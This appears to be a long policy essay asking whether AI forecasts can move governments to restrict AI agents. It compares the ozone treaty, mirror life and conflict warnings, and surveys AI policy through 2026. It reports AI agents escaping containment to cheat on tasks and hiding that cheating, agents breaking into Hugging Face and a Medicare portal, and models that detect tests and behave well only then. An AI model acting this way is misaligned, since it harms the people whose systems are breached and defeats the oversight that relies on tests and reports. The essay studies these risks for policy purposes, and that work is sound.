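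The science was only partly settled when they signed. Chemists had confirmed the basic reactions in the laboratory, but some scientists still thought that air currents explained the ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying through it on the day of the signing, and two weeks later scientists announced the results that tied it to chlorine. According to the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their calculations because nobody could explain it. The hole probably affected them anyway, since newspapers and television had shown it to voters around the world.

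Certainty mattered less because the treaty's expected benefits far exceeded its costs. Around the time it was signed, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. In the two-state game, restraint was therefore the better choice whatever the rival did. Acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the agency had overestimated the benefits fiftyfold.

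The negotiators gave countries that expected to gain less more reason to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so those countries lost more trading partners as others joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch from CFCs.

Because the science might change, the treaty also required regular expert reviews, after which members could tighten the limits. In March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production. Every UN member has since joined the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

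States therefore agreed to binding limits based on a forecast much less certain than today's climate forecasts. This supports the forecasting reply, but in the 11 years before the hole appeared, the same basic forecast had led to little more than bans on spray cans. A treaty on AI agents could copy the ozone treaty's trade rules and regular reviews, but it would be much harder to match the low cost or the prospect that companies would earn money from the replacement.

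### Mirror life

Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. In theory, a bacterium made entirely of the opposite forms would work like an ordinary one. But immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria depend largely on the shape of their targets, so they might not work against it, and it could cause unstoppable infections in people, animals and crops.

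The December 2024 warning about mirror life came from 38 scientists, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. They published a 299-page technical report on 12 December and asked funders not to support work towards mirror life and scientists to pause it (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025). *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. Officials could hardly suspect those scientists of exaggerating to win research funding.

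Scientists warned about the danger of mirror life in the journal *Science* in 1992, but governments still funded work towards it. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded 4 million dollars to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders supported related projects. The 2024 warning included a much more detailed analysis and came when mirror life looked more feasible.

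The danger remains uncertain. Mirror bacteria are probably still 10 to 30 years away. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against one, but there is less evidence that it could evade the immune system. The biochemist David Perrin doubts that it could, according to BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*. Short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. Perrin expects mirror organisms to be far less dangerous than drug-resistant germs.

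Restricting mirror bacteria makes sense even without an answer, because little would be lost. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), mirror bacteria have no substantial benefit by most accounts, whereas nuclear weapons gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting medicines, but drug companies can produce them without making a living mirror cell. A ban on the organism would therefore still allow most of the valuable research.

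The response has been quick but mostly voluntary. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Several American funders have said they will not fund such work, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but as of February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one. This disappointed the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who thought a ban on deliberately creating mirror life was a simple request.

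International bodies paid more attention to mirror life in 2026. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In July, GCBR Organization Updates reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had jointly said that mirror organisms should never be created. The British government also promised to work on reducing the risk. But in November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) described policy discussions as still emerging.

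Voluntary restraint can lead to rules, though slowly. In 2012 influenza researchers paused experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the American policies on such research that followed. In July 2026, 14 years after the pause, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for the areas of biology that the government considers most dangerous.

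Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. A working mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would be an important step towards a mirror cell, but it could also make drug molecules easier to produce. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the warning, argues for a limit well before the final dangerous step, because even a small violation of a later limit would put the world at risk. One option is to let companies sell short pieces of mirror DNA but nothing close to a whole genome.

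The same reasoning would put a limit on AI agents well below the level at which people might lose control of them. Such a margin would mean giving up some useful research tools in biology, but in AI it could rule out products that companies already sell.

Mirror life is the closest precedent for giving up a technology before it has harmed anyone, but it is an easy case. No company earns money from mirror bacteria, no government believes it is losing a race to build them, and nobody could build one this year. Restraint will be harder if synthetic biology makes them cheap to build. Sana Zakaria, of RAND Europe, found that many experts thought self-regulation might be enough until researchers took them through scenarios of how it could fail. Many then concluded that existing rules were inadequate. If officials react the same way, a predictor's explanation of how a catastrophe could unfold might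 persuade them more than the probability it gives.

### What makes a warning persuasive

In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto studied how three governments and three international organisations responded to warnings of conflict in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), they reject the usual explanation that leaders simply lack the will to act. After a disaster, people remember the warnings that came true and forget how many others competed for attention. The warnings that came true were often fewer and vaguer than they later seemed.

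Meyer concludes from this research that the most effective warners tend to have a record of accurate analysis and some personal trust from earlier contact with the decision-maker. They also tend to share the decision-maker's broad political outlook, understand the decision-maker's priorities, and be willing to risk their careers. A Scientist AI could build a record, but it would have no personal relationship with a minister and no career to lose. A scientist who gives up a research programme or a diplomat who speaks out against orders shows how seriously they take the danger. A machine cannot show this through personal sacrifice, so a respected person might have to vouch for its forecast.

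The predictor would do better at overcoming officials' suspicion. Meyer observes that officials hear many warnings, usually accompanied by requests for money, and learn to look for the self-interest behind each one. Scientist AI's design directly addresses this suspicion, provided that officials also trust the people who built it.

Warnings also work better when they come with something officials can do at once. But a warner who recommends a measure that seems politically impossible loses credibility. In early 2020, British officials considered a lockdown like China's inconceivable and did not study it in depth. A predictor could avoid part of this problem because it would not have to recommend anything. It could answer officials' questions about a measure that no adviser would risk proposing, but somebody would still have to ask them.

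Better forecasts may not help if officials would rather not know about a danger. Alexander George and Jane Holl argued in a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict that leaders often resist a warning because accepting it would force them to make a hard decision. They also thought leaders could use an uncertain warning to justify modest steps, such as collecting more information and rehearsing their response in case the danger grew. Governments could similarly train inspectors and draft restrictions on AI agents before they are ready to impose them.

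This research compares only a few conflicts, so it cannot show how much each quality of a warning matters. These warnings also differ from warnings about AI because the governments warned were mostly deciding whether to help other people, and were not being asked to give up a technology of their own.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Cost of acting | Who had to act | Substitutes | Visible harm before the main response | Trigger agreed in advance |
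|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | High | Almost every country | Cheap for electricity, weaker elsewhere | Some | No |
| Somalia, 2011 | Low for donors | A few donors, with access through armed groups | Not relevant | Yes | No |
| Bangladesh floods, 2020 | Very low | One agency and its funders | Not relevant | No | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Low for preparation, very high for lockdowns | Every government | Few until vaccines arrived | Yes | Only insurance that paid late |
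| Ozone | Low | A few producers at first, then every country | Ready for sprays, expected for other uses | Yes, but the cause was unproven | No, but regular reviews |
| Mirror life | Very low so far | A few laboratories and funders | Mirror molecules without living cells | No | No |

In the two cases where people acted before any visible harm, Bangladesh and mirror life, they gave up very little by acting. The response that required the most sacrifice, the lockdowns of 2020, came only when people were already dying in large numbers. A restriction on AI agents would have to come early and require a large sacrifice, and none of these cases is a precedent for that. More encouragingly, only a few companies can build the most capable agents, much as a few companies made most CFCs.

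We cannot use these cases to estimate how often governments heed warnings, because they are all famous, and disasters that governments prevent seldom become famous. Suppose governments receive 100 correct warnings and act in time on 60. If historians write about 20 of the 40 ignored warnings but only 5 of the 60 successes, the success rate in the history books will be 5 out of 25, or 20 percent, although the true rate is 60 percent.

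Most false alarms are also missing from the famous cases. In 1976 American health officials feared a repeat of the deadly 1918 influenza, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people within a few months. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness. The officials had responded much faster than donors did in Somalia, and critics cited the programme as an overreaction for years afterwards.

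## What has moved governments on AI up to December 2026

By December 2026, governments had heard forecasts of AI catastrophe for more than three years. Since the summer, they had also faced AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Their response is the most direct evidence on whether forecasts can persuade governments to restrict AI agents. They made many promises and passed a few disclosure laws, but no state is known to have restricted building agents above some level of capability.

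### Warnings from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. That October, President Biden ordered AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026), less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

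California came closer to a lasting rule. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and asked a group of experts for one. A year later, after the experts reported, he signed a weaker law on transparency and incident reporting. This somewhat supports the forecasting reply, because an official asked for something like a forecast and then acted. But AI companies had lobbied hard against the first bill, so the missing analysis may have been a convenient reason to reject it.

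Governments also commissioned a regular scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, in February 2026, drew on 100 experts and was 220 pages long but made no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio said at its launch that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, the United States and China race each other, and, in one of two endings, AI kills everyone.

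By September 2026 the warnings relied more on events than on theory. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Bengio asked states to license the most powerful AI as they license medicines and nuclear energy, to make developers report incidents, and to require liability insurance. He is building the predictor, but in this speech, his most prominent appeal to governments, he called the dangers imminent without giving a probability of catastrophe or any other numerical forecast.

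### What governments did in 2026

| Date | Move | Reason officials gave | Binding on |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Three companies agree to early US government tests of their models | The models' capabilities and security | The three companies, by agreement |
| June | US executive order on sharing models that are good at hacking | Cybersecurity and American leadership | Nobody |
| 12 June | US export controls on two Anthropic models | No public explanation | Anthropic, for under three weeks |
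| 16 September | European Commission invites AI companies to talks | The companies' own efforts to slow down | Nobody |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Risks including models that break into systems | Nobody by law |
| September and November | US talks with China | Human control of AI | Nobody, on the published terms |
| 9 November | Paris Call | AI safety and security in general | Nobody by law |
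| November | Australia plans tougher AI rules | The breach of its Medicare portal | Nobody yet |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework within a year | The need to manage AI risks | Nobody |
| 30 November | Britain calls for permanent human control of AI | A forecast that AI may soon improve itself | Nobody |
| 3 December | The six companies set dates under the accord | Carrying out the accord | Nobody by law |

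The American measures of May and June mostly concerned hacking. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Newsday reported that Trump called off signing a broader order in May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The version he signed in June only invites companies to share their models. Three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) criticized the government for still keeping its framework for reviewing the models confidential.

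Only one measure in the table forced a developer to withdraw a model. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most advanced models. Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American firms use Mythos again, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It had lifted the controls by 1 July, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

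The episode shows that a government can switch off a leading model almost at once under a law it already enforces. Its reason for doing so is less clear. Reuters' headline gives fear of cyberattacks as the reason, but *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department never explained the controls and that they followed a dispute in which the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The order limited who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from building the next one.

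### From "hoax" to accord

In July a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth it. According to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026), Trump replied two days later that AI destroying humanity was a "hoax" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

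Fifteen days after that, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, which federal agencies must now use under an order Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, describes. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the accord's four layers:

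1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (Political Wire, *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal*, 2026), but it creates no legal duties. In October he also announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board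 review by that January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

Trump had become more willing to accept precautions, but not regulation. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he told foreign leaders in November that AI's "bad elements" had to be managed carefully and that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

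### Calls for international control

In September, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Each government can therefore decide what it promised, and neither has a way to check on the other.

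Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, but neither the United States nor China did. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, though his deadline has no legal force.

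The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the reason closest to a forecast. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from his office, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and he plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight and incident reporting when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He has put these international principles ahead of a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee asked for one in September. His warning has therefore led to a diplomatic campaign, but not yet to a binding rule in Britain.

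By November, the Australian government was planning tougher AI rules in response to a break-in by an OpenAI agent. The agent broke into a government Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

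### Binding rules and their limits

Since August 2025 the European Union has required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. California's 2025 law requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Neither law limits capability, so a company can comply with both and still build a more capable agent.

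The measure that most directly limits the building of powerful AI is the United States' restriction on exports of advanced chips to China, in place since 2022. The restriction is binding, but its purpose is to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. Chinese companies find it harder to train large models, while American companies can continue.

American voters have also imposed limits on data centres. In November 2026 they sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution, and forecasts of catastrophe had little influence. The votes may slow AI development somewhat, although a company can build in another town.

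### Why timing does not prove cause

The order of these events suggests that incidents moved governments after forecasts had failed to. The accord's clause about models that enter systems in unintended ways is direct evidence for this. Mascellino connects its wording to reports from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models that had done so. In an October letter, more than 400 scientists asked for an international body to record such failures. Canada's AI minister had recently suggested a similar body, according to Nichols (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

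But companies disclosed so many incidents that almost any decision would have followed one closely. Suppose they disclosed one every ten days on average, at random times. The chance of at least one disclosure in the two weeks before any given date would then be

1 − e^(−14/10) ≈ 0.75.

Incidents were so frequent that about three quarters of government moves would come within two weeks of one even if incidents had no influence. New forecasts also appeared often, so many moves would come close to a forecast by chance too.

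Several other things changed at the same time. AI became more capable, which made alarming incidents and forecasts more common. The leading companies began asking for restraint. American politicians faced midterm elections in November, and Trump was preparing to meet Xi. Comparing 2026 with 2023 therefore cannot isolate the effect of the incidents. Australia is a better test because the breach happened there, but governments that had no such breach were also making proposals that month, so Australia might have acted anyway.

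Officials' stated reasons do not show for certain what moved them either. A president who has called the danger a hoax can more easily say he is stopping hackers than say he has changed his mind about catastrophe. Companies may have wanted a voluntary accord to avoid a law. The June export controls show how little outsiders may know about even a binding decision.

Forecasts may also have made the incidents more persuasive. Bengio said in AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time". Without years of warnings that agents might escape their developers' control, officials could have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure. Similarly, the ozone hole alarmed people partly because chemists had already explained how CFCs could destroy ozone. A predictor could add to this effect by publishing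 probabilities for specific incidents in advance. If it had given a high probability to a breach like the one in July, officials would have had a reason to take its next forecast seriously.

A demonstrated capability can also produce a quick response. In late 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before they told the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. Officials did not need to trust a forecast, because British experts could confirm the discovery. They acted to protect the networks but did not restrict the models that had found the weaknesses.

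### Officials who want to race

Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, one of the most detailed forecasts of AI catastrophe. But when Douthat asked whether the United States might need to pause, Vance stressed the danger of stopping alone. He wondered whether China would pause too, and raised the possibility that Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese AI. His answer fits the game in which each state races because it expects its rival to race.

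Six months earlier, in November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had gone further by recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Its members took seriously the idea that AI might soon match people at most mental work, and concluded that the United States should get there before China.

Most officials who want to race reject the forecast of catastrophe. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump argued that a slowdown would squander the American lead over China, and he listed the danger of AI alongside climate change among his "hoaxes". He accepts that AI will be extremely powerful but not that people might lose control of it. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House celebrated agreements to put advanced AI on classified military networks and called the American military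 "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". For officials who think this way, a more convincing forecast that covered only AI's power would be another reason to hurry.

Trump and his allies also attacked the motives of the people giving warnings. Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and took it as a sign of conspiracy that they were now doing so. His adviser David Sacks has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Research on warnings of conflict suggests that people are more convincing when they risk something of their own, but AI companies' apparent willingness to lose money made Trump more suspicious.

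A predictor without goals is meant to remove this kind of suspicion, but Canada and Germany are funding it, and its best-known advocate has asked the Security Council to regulate American companies. A president who believes his opponents are inventing the danger would probably see the predictor as their tool, at least until American auditors he trusted had examined it.

### What Bengio learned from briefing governments

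Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his long conversations with officials can work because he has time to answer each of their objections. He has also written for newspapers and appeared on the evening news, but found this was not enough. Brief messages catch people's attention only when they concern things people already worry about, such as jobs or the effect of AI on children. Governments may then regulate those things without addressing the risk of catastrophe.

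It is hard to hold long conversations with enough legislators to pass a law. Four hours with each of the 535 members of the US Congress would take 2,140 hours, more than a working year for one person. An AI predictor could answer questions from all 535 at once. Those answers might be more useful than the figure it publishes, if its developers did not train it to win arguments.

Bengio does not expect argument to be enough even then. He said that for most people "reason alone is weak" against an opposing emotion, and that another emotion is needed to counter it. In his own case, he had read about the danger for years and had a student who was very worried about it, but he wanted to feel good about his work and told himself that the danger was far off. Love for his children changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT. Something similar may have happened to Biden, whose deputy chief of staff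 told the Associated Press in 2023 that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

Bengio contrasted climate change with COVID-19. He said that when people look outside, they do not see catastrophic climate change or "robots killing people", so they focus on more immediate worries. In the pandemic, governments changed course radically within weeks because the public took the danger seriously. In September 2026 he told the *Guardian* that AI was "nearing that point", as The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026) reports. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, since governments imposed lockdowns only after the virus had spread. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, worried that there might be very little time between people noticing the danger from AI and the most important decisions.

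Bengio also declined to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which, according to Wiblin, he had put at 20 percent in 2023. He now says that nobody has the scientific data to calculate such a number, and that the uncertainty justifies precaution. This is consistent with his hope that a Scientist AI could eventually reason about such questions better than he can, but he evidently does not think governments should wait for its answer.

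All this is one advocate's experience. Officials who give Bengio several hours are probably more open to his views than those who don't, and he did not say how many of them changed a policy afterwards. He admits he has no sure way to make loss of control a leading concern for governments. Wiblin mentioned an experiment that partly supports Bengio. People who read a long essay on the problem of controlling AI often became more concerned, whichever of many arguments the essay used, so time spent thinking about the danger may matter more than the particular argument.

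### Public opinion

Most Americans already wanted AI rules before the incidents of 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development. A survey that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. The institute's choice of questions may have raised that figure, but Gallup also found majority support for regulation.

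These majorities did not produce a federal restriction. People can support a rule in a poll and still vote on prices or immigration, and a legislator gains little by fighting a rich industry over an issue that decides few votes. The data centre ballots show that AI can become a voting issue when it raises people's own bills. If AI incidents began to shut down banks or hospitals, voters might care as much about dangerous agents, but they would be reacting to harm that a forecast was supposed to prevent.

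Public concern also depends on whom people trust. Trump accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI, so some of his supporters may come to see worrying about AI as disloyal. The November statement criticising Anthropic brought together safety researchers and people who want faster AI progress, which suggests opinion has not yet split completely along party lines.

### If-then commitments and Anthropic's promise to pause

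An if-then commitment avoids the need to agree on a forecast. A developer promises in advance to take a stated measure, such as stopping training until better safeguards are ready, if a model shows a stated dangerous ability. Officials need to accept only that a test has found that ability in the model, not that a catastrophe is 20 percent likely.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, see this as an improvement on how governments normally prepare, by ranking dangers by likelihood and harm and planning for the worst. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 per year. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 0.02 percent chance that AI would nearly wipe out humanity by 2030. Spread evenly over eight years, this is 1 in 40,000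 per year, which is above the British limit. Superforecasters gave a 0.0001 percent chance, or 1 in 8 million per year, which is far below it. A predictor that officials trusted could therefore determine whether the assessment includes such a danger.

Mengesha and colleagues would rather governments work out what powers they would need in many different crises, however likely each one is. In a small trial, they rated 13 of 65 possible government powers, such as shutting down a model or organising joint international action. They judged 12 of the 13 indispensable in some scenarios where people lose control of AI, meaning that lacking any one of them could make the response fail. The researchers did the rating themselves and treat the results only as an illustration. Their approach would help a government respond to an escaped agent, but it would not by itself stop anyone from building one.

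Developers set different thresholds for tripwires, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Countries can also disagree about where the danger begins, as they have in climate negotiations. Transformer reports that safety testing before release is getting harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would not trigger the promised measure.

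The best-known commitment of this kind was Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to publish regular risk reports. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, less careful ones would lead the field and the world might be less safe.

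Critics saw this as proof that a company will abandon such a promise once keeping it becomes expensive. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, published a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Mengesha and colleagues likewise conclude that voluntary restraint usually gives way to commercial pressure unless someone verifies and enforces it.

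Anthropic's reason and its critics' complaint can both be right. If a rival will race anyway, a company that pauses alone may achieve little, but a promise that lasts only until rivals get close gives nobody else a reason to hold back. Altman said in September that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Bengio told the Security Council that the companies could already slow down, but that states should not count on them to do so.

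If-then commitments were first proposed for states as well as companies. A law could solve part of Anthropic's problem by requiring every American developer to stop at the same threshold. No developer would then fall behind an American rival by stopping, although all of them might still fall behind China. None of the accord's four layers sets such a threshold, so a company could legally keep training a model even after an auditor reported that the company's controls do not work.
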